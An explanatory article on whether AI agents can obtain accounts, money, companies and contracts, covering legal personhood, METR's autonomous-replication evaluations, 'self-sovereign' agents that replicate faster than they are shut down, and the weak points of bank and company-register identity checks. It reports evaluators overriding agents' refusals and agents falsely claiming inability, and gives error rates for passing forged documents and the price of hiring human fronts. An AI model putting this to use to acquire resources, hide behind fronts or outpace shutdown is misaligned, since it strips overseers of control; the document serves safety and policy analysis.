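# AI agents acquiring accounts, money, companies and contracts

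## What would it mean for an AI agent to have its own accounts, money or company?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, with little or no human direction in between. Where a chatbot can list flights, an agent can also pick one, fill in the airline's form and pay. Agents browse the web, write and run programs and use online services that charge per call, and all of these activities eventually require an account, a card number or a signature. People and firms meet such requirements with an identity that can be checked, but software has no birth certificate or entry in a company register. Whether an agent can still obtain accounts, money, companies and contracts depends partly on how capable it is and partly on which person or firm backs it.

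An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whom its acts bind. Lawyers and economists have long used the word for the clients of brokers and asset managers. Gong (2026) applies it to software in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, writing that the legal principal remains a human or an institution even when an agent carries out all the operations.

### What software can own

An AI agent cannot currently own accounts, money or a company, because it is not a legal person, meaning something the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings and companies are legal persons. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that can differ from one kind of holder to another. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it. The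 paper discusses giving AI systems some form of legal personality as a "perhaps radical" option, which might fill gaps in liability but might also let developers avoid liability by shifting it to their software.

AI systems are not legal persons in the United States either, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed laws to keep it that way. Since no AI system had rights to lose, these laws mainly stop judges from recognising one as a person in a ruling. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would explicitly bar AI systems from owning or holding title to property, including financial accounts. Delaware, by contrast, was considering a law to let agents manage companies, Quinn reported in November in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026)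 describes a proposed entity that could sign contracts, own property and be sued within a supervised pilot. The legal person would still be the entity, not the model running it.

Engineers use "have" more loosely than lawyers do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in automated commerce, defines an autonomous financial agent as software that keeps financial assets and payment instruments from one session to the next, plans and carries out transactions by itself without human approval for each one, and interacts with outside systems such as payment networks. The definition excludes tools that wait for a human to confirm, trading bots that follow fixed rules, and chatbots that only give advice. It does not require ownership, so a payment credential on loan from a customer counts.

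Control and legal ownership differ most with a self-custodied wallet, a cryptocurrency account controlled by whoever holds its secret key. No firm opens the account or checks the holder's identity. An AI agent with the key can move the money, though it legally owns none of it.

### Delegated, fronted and unaided access

"An agent's account" therefore means one of three arrangements. Suppose an agent needs a server, a computer in a cloud provider's data centre that customers rent by the hour.

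Under *delegated access*, the agent uses an account registered to a verified person who has agreed to this. For example, an engineer opens the account, attaches the firm's card and gives the agent a login, which the engineer can cancel if the work goes wrong. In one such task in 2023, researchers gave an agent an account with Amazon's cloud service and told it to install a small open language model on a server there. The agent had to configure the machine and write some code, but nobody asked it to identify itself.

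*Fronted access* begins the same way, with a real person opening the account and passing the checks, but that person then hands over the login and takes no further part. The agent decides what runs on the server and for how long. The person may be a friend doing a favour or the paid director of a company that exists only on paper. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that shell companies and trusts do not free an agent from people, because they still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. The authorities therefore have somebody to question, though that person may know very little.

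In *unaided access*, no consenting person stands behind the account. The agent fills in the provider's form and arranges payment itself. Using a stolen login also counts, because the person named on the account never agreed. The 2023 researchers saw one crude attempt during a phishing exercise against a volunteer, when their agent searched for web hosts and tried to sign up with two of them under a placeholder email address. It gave up on the first when it met a security check, and got stuck on the second clicking the wrong part of the page. Models have improved greatly since then, so this failure doesn't show what agents can do now.

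Suppose the server starts sending spam. With delegated access, the provider can contact a customer who is responsible for the agent and can stop it. With fronted access, the provider reaches someone who is formally responsible but may not know how to stop the agent. With unaided access, the provider can switch off the machine but has nobody to contact.

Banks and some other firms must by law establish who their customers are, before and during the relationship, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). Gong observes that in traditional finance an agent cannot become a counterparty without going through account opening, KYC and money-laundering screening, and somebody has to settle who is liable for it. These checks affect unaided access most directly. At sign-up they may not separate delegated from fronted access, since in both cases the applicant is a real and willing person, and the two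 differ in who controls the account afterwards.

### Why money and computing power matter to safety researchers

An instrumental capability is an ability that is useful for reaching many different goals, such as the ability to get money. The argument that AI systems might seek such capabilities for themselves goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The paper claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

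Omohundro later simplified the argument with a chess example. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues roughly that if a system's goal is to play good chess, and more resources make for better chess, then it should try to get more resources. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting both. Omohundro extends this reasoning to breaking into computers and robbing banks.

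It is hard to dispute that resources would help an agent achieve its goals, but this does not show that seeking them would be worthwhile overall. A chess-playing robot that robbed a bank and was switched off as a result could no longer play chess. Omohundro's definition already allows that design can counteract a drive, but experiments are needed to show how reliably it does so.

Philosophers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the general claim that a wide range of ends have common means. Gallow, who examines the claim using decision theory, gives as examples self-preservation, the preservation of one's desires, self-improvement and resource acquisition. Gallow's target is Nick Bostrom's much larger 2014 conclusion that the default outcome of creating a machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe. One can doubt that conclusion and still accept that an agent can do more,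 for good or ill, with money and computing power than without them, which is enough to make its ability to acquire them worth measuring.

The measuring began in 2023 with the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities (abilities that could let a model cause severe harm). Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined *autonomous replication and adaptation*, or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

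- earn an income, whether honestly (by freelancing, say) or through crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else of value it holds, into extra computing power;
- set up a working copy of itself on another machine, including its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software, and make itself better;
- notice that a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

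The definition does not require a model to steal its own weights from its developer, because it was meant to set a threshold that would still be useful if the weights had already leaked.

They then wrote twelve tasks, each with instructions for the agent, a prepared starting point and criteria for a human grader. The tasks included the server, the phishing exercise and creating a Bitcoin wallet ready to send and receive payments. The tasks were meant to be easier than ARA itself, so an agent capable of ARA should manage most or all of them. An agent that fails is therefore probably far from being capable of ARA, but passing does not show that an agent could survive on its own. The four agents in the study, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, completed only the easiest tasks.

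This definition is now historical. Researchers dispute whether ARA should still have priority, and METR has moved to other questions. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal set of agents running without humans knowing.

### Can it, may it, would it

Kinniment and colleagues tested what their agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do. The models had been trained to refuse unethical requests, and in the phishing run the agent refused ten times, about 6% of its actions. An overseer replaced each refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. In other refusals, agents claimed to be unable to do something. One found a suitable telephone service, then said that, as a language model, it could not create an account there. The researchers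 classed such statements as false and edited them out too.

Their procedure isolates *capability*, which is whether an agent can do something, from *propensity*, which is how likely it is to do it unprompted, and *authority*, which is whether it is allowed to. If the engineer tells the agent to rent one server, through a login that would let it rent fifty, the agent has the capability to rent fifty and the authority to rent one. Its propensity is the chance that it rents a second unasked. A spending limit on the card reduces the agent's capability, while an instruction reduces only its authority and works only as far as the agent follows it.

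Authority is harder to trace than the example suggests, because an agent may rely on an outside data supplier, a wallet operator or another agent, each with its own suppliers. According to Gong, one must now ask whether every economically material step stayed within the principal's mandate, not only whether a person or account had authorisation.

Omohundro's argument is about whether an agent would try to get money, while the ARA tests measured whether it could. Neither is evidence for the other. For example, an agent that never seeks money unprompted may be very good at getting it when a criminal asks.

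### From an email address to a contract

The means of acting in the world build on one another. A typical order runs as follows.

| Link | What it makes possible | When an agent can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address and phone number | Signing up for services that send a confirmation code | When a principal lends an existing account |
| Online account | Using a provider's tools, selling work, storing data | When a service takes payment without registration |
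| Means of payment | Paid services, above all computing | When the principal pays, or the service is free |
| Computing power | Running programs, or further copies of the agent | When somebody else already hosts the agent and it needs no more |
| Bank account | Receiving and sending ordinary money | When both sides accept cryptocurrency |
| Company | A legal person that can own assets and hold accounts | When a human principal's own name will do |
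| Contract | Promises that a court will enforce, such as a lease or a loan | When the exchange is immediate and nobody needs a court |

The order is not strict. A business bank account requires an existing business, so in that case the company comes first. Contracts also appear long before the bottom row, because opening almost any online account means accepting the provider's terms.

One of the two most important shortcuts is for a willing person to give the agent the account, money or company it needs. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents often failed to create accounts with email providers and similar services, so they supplied the credentials for most tasks, and an email account and a debit card for the phishing task. An agent can therefore score well on tests like these without showing that it could have obtained any of these things unaided.

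The other shortcut is a self-custodied cryptocurrency wallet, which lets an agent pay for things without a bank. Some cloud services and sellers of access to AI models already accept cryptocurrency, so an agent can in principle buy computing power directly from its wallet. A wallet is less useful for renting an office or collecting a salary.

### The self-sovereign agent

If an agent could earn money, buy computing power with it and use that to earn more, it could fund its own operation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sovereign agent" for one that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, covers its costs without a fixed sponsor, can move or copy itself between machines, and adapts when conditions change.

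They describe four levels on the way there. At Level 1 a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the means of payment, which is delegated access under another name, and anyone who revokes the credentials stops the agent. Level 2 begins when the agent controls funds and breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The left side is expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The right side is the cost of running the model, paying for outside tools, renting machines, transferring money and repeating failed attempts. The paper cites a developer who reported that an agent wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It also cites the maker of a cheap model, which put the running cost at about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use. These figures come from different systems, and the second excludes most of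 the costs on the right side, so they are only illustrative, but they suggest that the margin can be thin.

A Level 2 agent breaks even, but it still depends on a particular host or an account that requires an identity, and shutting that down stops the agent, whatever its balance. A Level 3 agent removes this weakness by setting up new instances of itself faster than others take them down. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code as platforms change their rules.

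Qu and colleagues call such agents a near-term possibility, but accept that none fully existed when they wrote in April 2026 and that operating costs may exceed revenue for now. They reply that an agent need not be profitable at everything, or all the time, and that a narrow line of work may be enough. Some object that cloud providers and governments will keep control, but they answer that central control affects how common these agents become, not whether they exist. This is a significant concession, because a few agents in hiding are a different problem from a market full of them. They argue, though, that even a few could do disproportionate damage if they copied themselves.

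Qu and colleagues expect some developers to launch a self-sovereign agent on purpose, for profit or as an experiment, and then give up control of it, so such an agent doesn't have to escape from anybody. It might start on a server in its developer's name, with the developer watching. Once the developer stops watching and leaves the account open, the agent's delegated access becomes fronted access, even though the software hasn't changed. If the agent then rents its next server without using anybody's name, its access is unaided.

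## Which identity checks stand in the way, and how reliable are they?

An AI agent that has no person's name to give can rent a server only from a provider that doesn't require one. How far it gets after that depends on whom it deals with, because banks, company registers, telephone operators and cloud providers check very different things. The table covers the main chokepoints, meaning steps that an agent cannot easily avoid and where somebody can check or refuse it.

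| Who checks | What they verify | Legal basis | When | Must a human being appear in person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank, personal account | Name, date of birth, address, identification number | Customer identification rule under the Bank Secrecy Act | Data before opening, verification within a reasonable time, monitoring afterwards | Not under federal law |
| US bank, company account | That the company exists, and the identity of the people named as its owners and controllers | The same rule, plus a 2016 rule on customer due diligence | At the first account, then when doubts arise | Not under federal law, but some banks insist |
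| Payment processor | The merchant's business and usually a person behind it | Money-transmission law in some cases, contracts with banks and card networks in others | At sign-up, with checks on payments afterwards | Rarely |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | The customer's identity | In the US, money-laundering rules for money transmitters | Usually at opening, with monitoring afterwards | Rarely, though many ask for a selfie |
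| Stablecoin issuer | The identity of the issuer's own customers | In the US, a 2025 statute; regulators proposed a detailed identification rule in June 2026 | At opening, under the proposal | Issuers generally work online |
| UK company register | The identity of directors and of the people who control the company | Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 | Directors before they take office, controllers within 14 days | No, though it is one option |
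| US state company register | Generally little beyond a completed form | State company law | At formation | No |
| Telephone operator | Anything from nothing, for some prepaid cards, to a government ID | National law, which varies widely | At sale or activation | Depends on the country |
| Cloud provider | Usually an email address, a phone number and a means of payment | Mostly the provider's own policy, though governments have proposed KYC duties | At sign-up, then when use looks abusive | No |

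Cloud providers and payment firms rely heavily on identity checks made by others. A provider that accepts a payment card learns little about its customer directly, but a bank should have identified the cardholder at some point. If the bank misidentified the cardholder, or the cardholder has since given the card to someone else, the provider will be wrong about who its customer is. Sign-up pages often add a CAPTCHA or another bot test, which is meant to check that the visitor is human but doesn't identify them.

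Cryptocurrency exchanges are the main place to convert the contents of a self-custodied wallet into ordinary money, and they generally have to identify the wallet's holder. An agent that pays only in cryptocurrency may never face that check. The rules for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, are still being developed. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposal from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), would bring stablecoin issuers under a bank-style identification rule. Even an issuer that identifies all its customers doesn't know everyone who holds its coins, because coins pass from wallet to wallet after they are issued.

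### How a US bank identifies a customer

Banks have the most developed checks in the table. Every US bank must have a written identification programme, and *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets its minimum contents.

Before a bank opens an account, it must collect the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is a human being. A US person or company gives a taxpayer number. Foreigners can instead give the number of a passport or of another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard. A customer still waiting for a taxpayer number may open an account if the bank confirms the application and gets the number later. A company applying for a taxpayer number must name a responsible party, an individual who answers to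 the tax authority. An agent could enter plausible values for all of this information, so collecting it does not stop anyone by itself.

The harder part is verification, for which a bank may examine documents, such as an unexpired driving licence or passport for a person, or certified articles of incorporation for a company. It may also use what the rule calls non-documentary methods: contacting the customer, comparing the details with a credit bureau or public database, asking other financial institutions for references, or obtaining a financial statement. Each bank chooses its own mix. Its programme must cover customers who open an account without appearing in person, so federal law doesn't require anybody to visit a branch. It also doesn't require every applicant to appear on camera.

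These procedures must give the bank a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. The rule sets no maximum error rate, and each bank fits its procedures to its size, location, customers and types of account. Two banks can therefore comply while running checks of very different strength.

A bank may also finish verifying a customer after opening the account, if it does so within a reasonable time. Its verification programme must set out how far the customer may use the account in the meantime, when the bank will close it after a failed verification, and when to report a suspicion to the authorities. A bank can rely on a check by another financial institution only if that institution is under federal supervision and signs a contract to certify its anti-money-laundering programme every year. A cloud provider that relies on a payment card to check identity has no such contract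 with the bank that issued the card.

Company accounts need a further step, because articles of incorporation show that a company exists but not who runs it. The bank has to identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, describes an ownership test, which covers anyone with at least a quarter of the equity, and a control test, which covers one person with significant responsibility for managing the company. The bank collects each person's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verifies their identity.

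A bank can normally accept a company's own statement of who owns or controls it, unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on that statement. The bank then verifies that the named owner is a real person with the stated date of birth, but it usually has only the company's statement as evidence that this person owns or controls the company.

Until February 2026, banks had to verify a company's owners again whenever it opened another account. FinCEN now requires this on only three occasions, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, a US government office that represents small businesses: when the customer opens its first account, when facts emerge that call earlier information into question, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it. The change also applies to securities dealers, mutual funds and some futures firms, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN grants exceptive relief to streamline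 beneficial ownership verification requirements*. A company that changes owners after opening its first account might therefore open a second without being asked about the new ones, if nothing has made the bank suspicious.

Next, the bank checks the customer against government lists. The identification rule covers lists of known or suspected terrorists, and sanctions law separately forbids US firms from dealing with people and companies the Treasury has blacklisted. Screening can stop a sanctioned person who applies under their own name, but it does not affect an AI agent unless the agent's principal or front is on a list.

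The last duty is to monitor the account for as long as it is open. Under the eCFR, banks must identify and report suspicious transactions and, depending on the risk, keep information about customers and beneficial owners up to date. Unlike the earlier steps, which concern the customer's identity, monitoring covers activity in the account. The bank also keeps the identifying data for five years after the account closes, so investigators have a name to start from even when the money is gone.

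Individual banks can go well beyond this minimum. For one class of limited liability company (LLC), Chase doesn't accept online applications. Every member, or every manager if the company has managers, must come to the branch with two forms of identification. Chase also asks for the company's tax number, its registration papers, a document listing its current members or managers, and details of everyone who owns 10% or more. No agent can walk into a branch, so a rule like this blocks unaided access more firmly than any software could, but a willing person with the right papers can still open the account for an agent.

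### The disappearance of US ownership reports

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, was meant to create a second source of information about who owns US companies by requiring most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies under an interim rule. On 11 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete what US persons had already reported, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The rule took effect when it was published three days later, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues' *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies*.

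Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their owners, but only the foreign ones. *Shall Be Maintained*, by the blogger davidlopezkurtz, cites an estimate that 99.98% of the entities Congress meant to cover are now exempt. The estimate comes from the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency.

Treasury says the change brings relief to millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections* opposes it. On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules and halt the deletion, arguing that FinCEN had in effect rewritten the statute. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says the exemption remains in force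 while the case proceeds, and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting. New York has its own disclosure law for LLCs, but Pillsbury's *CTA Update* (2026) notes that it took effect with a narrower scope than the state first intended.

How much this matters for AI agents is debatable. Companies wrote the reports themselves, and one willing to name a front to its bank could have named the same front to FinCEN. Still, a false report would have been an offence in itself, and investigators could have compared it with the bank's records. Without the reports, a US company that never opens a bank account may never have to tell any federal anti-money-laundering body who controls it, and a company dealing only in cryptocurrency could do without a bank account.

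### Identity verification at Companies House

Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Companies House, which keeps the UK company register, made identity verification mandatory on 18 November 2025. Directors must now verify their identity before their company can be incorporated or before they can join the board of an existing one. The rule also covers people with significant control, the UK's near equivalent of beneficial owners. *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that these can be people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions without any formal ownership. A new person with significant control has 14 days to verify, so a company can exist for up to two weeks before the register has a verified identity for the person behind it.

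An applicant can verify their identity for Companies House without being British, visiting Britain or meeting an official. The government's instructions, *Verify your identity for Companies House*, describe an online route for anyone with a biometric passport from any country, a UK photo driving licence or one of a few other permits. Some UK residents can instead use their bank details, their National Insurance number and security questions. *How to prove your identity for Companies House at the Post Office* describes another route, in which post office staff photograph the applicant and scan the original document. An accountant or solicitor authorised by Companies House can also carry out the check.

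Compliance has been high but slow. One year on, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90% of live companies had complied and that people had verified for more than 12 million appointments. The work led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data and uncovered 14,000 inaccurate addresses of controllers. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gives the exact share at 11 November as 88.1%. Another 11.4%, or over 600,000 of the roughly 5.5 million companies on the register, were "on a route" towards compliance or enforcement.

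Compliance looks lower when people are counted, at least for the summer. At the end of June only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had given Companies House a verified identity, according to Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026). The two measures aren't comparable, since the deadline for most existing directors depended on their company's annual filing, but they suggest a late rush to verify. By May the registrar had already sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance, according to a freedom of information request by Spotlight on Corruption (*Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement*, 2026).

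The checks also have gaps. According to *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force*, checks on companies that serve as directors of other companies, on limited partnerships, and on the officers of companies that control other companies were to start later. A chain of companies can therefore still sit between a verified human and the business at the bottom.

Penalties have so far been light. The Insolvency Service won its first convictions for these offences in September 2026, and its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) lists fines of £80, £166 and £307 before costs. Two of the three directors had kept acting without verifying, and the third had verified but let a colleague carry on without doing so. Two of them eventually completed the check, which suggests neglect by real people more than an attempt to hide behind invented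 ones. Such fines may have little effect on foreign directors. Tax Policy Associates (2025), a British think tank, expects these directors to ignore them and considers prosecution impossible in practice.

The UK reform is a real obstacle to an AI agent setting up its own company without human help. The company now needs a director with a verified identity, whereas an invented name might have been enough before. How effective the reform is depends on how well the checks detect forged documents and impostors.

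### Error rates for documents and faces

In a typical remote identity check, software judges whether the identity document is genuine, compares its photograph with a selfie, and tries to confirm that the selfie comes from a live person in front of the camera. The best public evidence on how reliable these checks are comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests that the US Department of Homeland Security ran on commercial products in 2025, which tested each of the three steps separately.

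Most of the products did poorly at validating identity documents. The testers gave seven products genuine documents from Maryland and California, along with fraudulent ones supplied through the department's own investigators. They measured the *false acceptance rate*, the share of fraudulent documents that a product passes, and the *false rejection rate*, the share of genuine ones that it refuses. Five products passed too many fraudulent documents to meet the minimum standard and four refused too many genuine ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product refused over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fraudulent ones.

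Individual products vary widely around the average, though. Microblink, a vendor, reports that its own product accepted 0.88% of fakes and refused 3.15% of genuine documents. Another product refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. If 10,000 people applied to a bank and 100 of them held forged documents, the bank would turn away about 312 honest applicants and admit about one forger at Microblink's rates, compared with about 59 honest applicants and 14 forgers at the other product's rates. A bank that loses money on every honest customer it turns away may well prefer the second product, and the "reasonable belief" standard leaves it some room to choose.

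Small error rates also add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The weaker of the two products that met the minimum standard for detecting fakes had a false acceptance rate of just under 5.7%. At that rate, at least one of twelve independent attempts would succeed about half the time, compared with about a tenth of the time at Microblink's rate. Real attempts aren't independent, since a product that catches a forgery once will probably catch it again, and firms can block repeat applicants. But software can make applications more cheaply than a person can, so a low error rate protects less against a persistent agent than against an occasional human fraudster.

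The products did better at matching faces. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of sixteen products met every minimum standard in the selfie track and five met the more demanding goals. The best result was 26 wrong matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, or roughly one in 300,000, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

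Such a figure somewhat overstates the technology's reliability, because it comes from pairing people at random, and a fraudster can look for a better match. When the testers paired people of similar demographic background, the median product made 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the sixteen kept the rate acceptable. Shufti, one of the five that met the goals, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 of these harder comparisons, or one in 5,000. That is still far better than most products did on documents, so the weak point in a remote check is more likely to be the document check than the face check.

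Checks for a live person vary more. In the rally's final track, six products asked the user to do something, such as turn their head, and twelve required no action from the user. The best of the eighteen let through none of the attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, but results varied widely overall. In an earlier round, one product failed on 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, while the median failed on 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

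These tests cover things that an attacker holds up to a camera. Deepfakes, which are AI-generated images or videos of a person, can also enter a check by other routes, and defences against those routes need separate tests. A good score in the rally therefore doesn't guarantee protection against deepfakes in general, especially since image and video generators have kept improving.

Tests of single components also don't give the failure rate of a whole identity check. A forger usually has to pass all three parts, and if their errors were independent, the chance of passing would be the product of the three rates. A document check that misses 5.7% of fakes and a face check that misses one impostor in 5,000 would together miss about one in 90,000. But a forger who can put their own photograph on a false document will pass the face check, so only the document check can stop them. The rally also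 didn't test other safeguards that may apply, such as staff reviewing doubtful cases or a bank comparing the details with a credit bureau's records.

Official figures on identity fraud at banks are large and hard to interpret. Coin Center's *Comment to FinCEN on AML/CFT Programs* quotes a US standards agency, according to which FinCEN linked $212 billion to identity-related suspicious activity in 2021 and as much as $394 billion by 2023. Coin Center lobbies for cryptocurrency users and was arguing that present identity systems work poorly. The sums cover activity that banks found suspicious, not money lost, and they don't separate forged documents from stolen accounts or from *synthetic identities*, which combine real and invented details into a person who doesn't exist. They show that false identities are a large problem for banks and that banks notice many of them, but not how often identity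 checks fail.

### Driving licences on a phone

One way to avoid the problems with documents is to use a *verifiable digital credential*, a record about a person that carries the issuer's digital signature, works only on a particular device, and needs a PIN, fingerprint or face to unlock it. Several US states issue driving licences in this form. A bank that receives one can check the signature cryptographically instead of judging whether a photograph of a plastic card looks right.

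On 8 September 2026 FinCEN and the federal bank regulators confirmed that banks may use verifiable digital credentials when they open accounts, in person or online. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*, an unexpired government credential can count as a documentary check if it shows nationality or residence and bears a photograph or similar safeguard. The bank also needs the technology to read it and must consider any signs of fraud. If a private company issued the credential, the bank must make sure that the company authenticates people as strictly as the bank would. Banks do not have to accept these credentials, and the guidance creates no new duties.

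Wide use of digital licences would make it harder for AI agents to gain access without human help, because a secure digital signature is much harder to forge than a picture of a card. But forgers could still use photographs of plastic cards at any bank that accepts them.

The effect on fronted access is much smaller. Anyone who has the phone and knows the PIN can use a PIN-protected credential, and the owner can give both away. A fingerprint or face check makes the credential harder to lend, but the owner can still unlock the phone, open the account and hand over the login.

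### Why a perfect check still passes a willing front

Even an identity check that caught every forgery and impostor would pass someone who applies with their own passport and face and then hands the account to an AI agent. The result would be correct, because the handover happens after the check.

Criminals were using real people as fronts long before there were AI agents. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes "muppet" directors, real people who lend their names to companies they don't control and whom fraudsters often recruit through Facebook. Many other fraudulent companies had directors who didn't exist. Before identity verification became mandatory, the think tank predicted that the requirement would make invented directors much harder to register and so push fraudsters to recruit more real ones.

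There is some sign that this happened. As the UK rules took effect, the fraud specialist Graham Barrow told *The Times* that the number of British people being paid to front companies controlled from overseas had already risen significantly. Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*, which relays his remarks, gives the going rate for a "ghost director" as £500 ($658). This is one expert's observation, not a count, but it is consistent with the incentives.

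The blog-writing agent in Qu and colleagues' example earned about $200 in a week, so the $658 price is a little over three weeks of its revenue, before costs. The price alone is therefore unlikely to stop an agent that earns money from hiring a front. But the agent would have to find and persuade someone, and that person could change their mind, keep the money or go to the police. Many agents won't face this difficulty, because a developer who deliberately launches one can act as its front for free.

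Verification still makes it more expensive to front companies at scale. A fraudster can invent a hundred directors for almost nothing, but has to pay a hundred real people, any of whom may reveal the scheme. One verified person who fronts dozens of companies is also easier to spot than dozens of invented directors. The front takes on a serious risk too. The UK government warns people not to sell or give away their identity, because they will be legally responsible for any debts criminals run up in their name. A front who understands this may ask for more than £500, or want to know what the company is doing.

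It is hard to estimate what share of fronts get caught, because undetected fronts look like ordinary customers and directors. The Insolvency Service's first convictions don't help, since they were for missing verification, and a front who has verified commits no offence of that kind. Figures for *money mules*, people who let others move money through their bank accounts, have the same problem. A mule's identity is usually genuine, so the bank tends to discover the arrangement only when the payments look wrong or a victim complains. Counts of closed accounts and prosecuted directors show that some fronts are caught, but the counts would rise if either detection improved or fronts became more common.

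Banks must therefore rely mainly on monitoring after an account is opened to detect a front. Chase, for instance, asks a new LLC about its line of business, annual sales, number of employees, and the types and volumes of transactions it expects. If a company that described itself as a small bakery starts receiving transfers from strangers and sending the money abroad within the hour, the bank has grounds to ask questions, and a front who knows nothing about the business will struggle to answer them. The bank would have much less reason to suspect an agent that sells software and spends the proceeds on servers, if its front described the business accurately.

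## Can agents open online accounts and rent cloud computing?

Ordinary websites rarely check a new user's identity the way a bank does. Email services and cloud providers mainly check that a new user is human and will pay, using methods that cost less than inspecting a passport. An AI agent that signs up without human help meets these checks first.

| Barrier | What the site looks at | Why an agent may fail |
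|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Whether the visitor can solve a puzzle that people find easy | It misreads the puzzle or clicks in the wrong place |
| Address reputation | The network (IP) address behind the request | Many agents run in data centres, where few human visitors are |
| Browser fingerprint | Screen size, fonts, time zone and other details that a browser reveals | The combination looks like automation software |
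| Email blocklist | The domain of the email address | The address comes from a throwaway service |
| Phone code | Whether the applicant can receive a text message | A number costs money and may require identification |
| Account age | How long the account has existed | New accounts cannot post, or sites treat them as spam |
| Settlement delay | Whether a payment has cleared | Earnings arrive days after the work |

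None of these barriers establishes who the applicant is. Most exist to stop spammers from opening thousands of accounts, so a site can tolerate an occasional bot.

### What happened when agents tried

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous instance of Anthropic's model Claude. The sender said it had been given a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, a budget for running the model, and 24 hours to raise the wallet's balance to $10. It also said it had been told not to use its operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity verification, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

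The agent wrote that identity verification blocked it "zero times in twenty hours". This was because other barriers stopped it first. CAPTCHAs kept it out of the newsletter service Substack, four servers of the social network Mastodon, and most servers of Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. GitHub, where programmers store code, blocked its data-centre internet address. The forum Hacker News let it register but then hid its posts, and a Lemmy server deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old. The payment firms Stripe and PayPal and the freelance marketplaces Upwork and Fiverr were no use because payments through them take about two days to arrive.

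Some of these obstacles come from how the operator set up the experiment. A two-day delay would stop an agent with a one-day deadline, but not one with a month. The agent also could not join Reddit because its server had too little memory to run a full browser, which a larger, inexpensive server would fix. It was under orders not to defeat identity verification, so the experiment did not test how well such verification works. It did find one marketplace of paid tasks for AI agents that required no identification, but the only job that would pay out in time involved staking $13.27 for a chance at $10.50.

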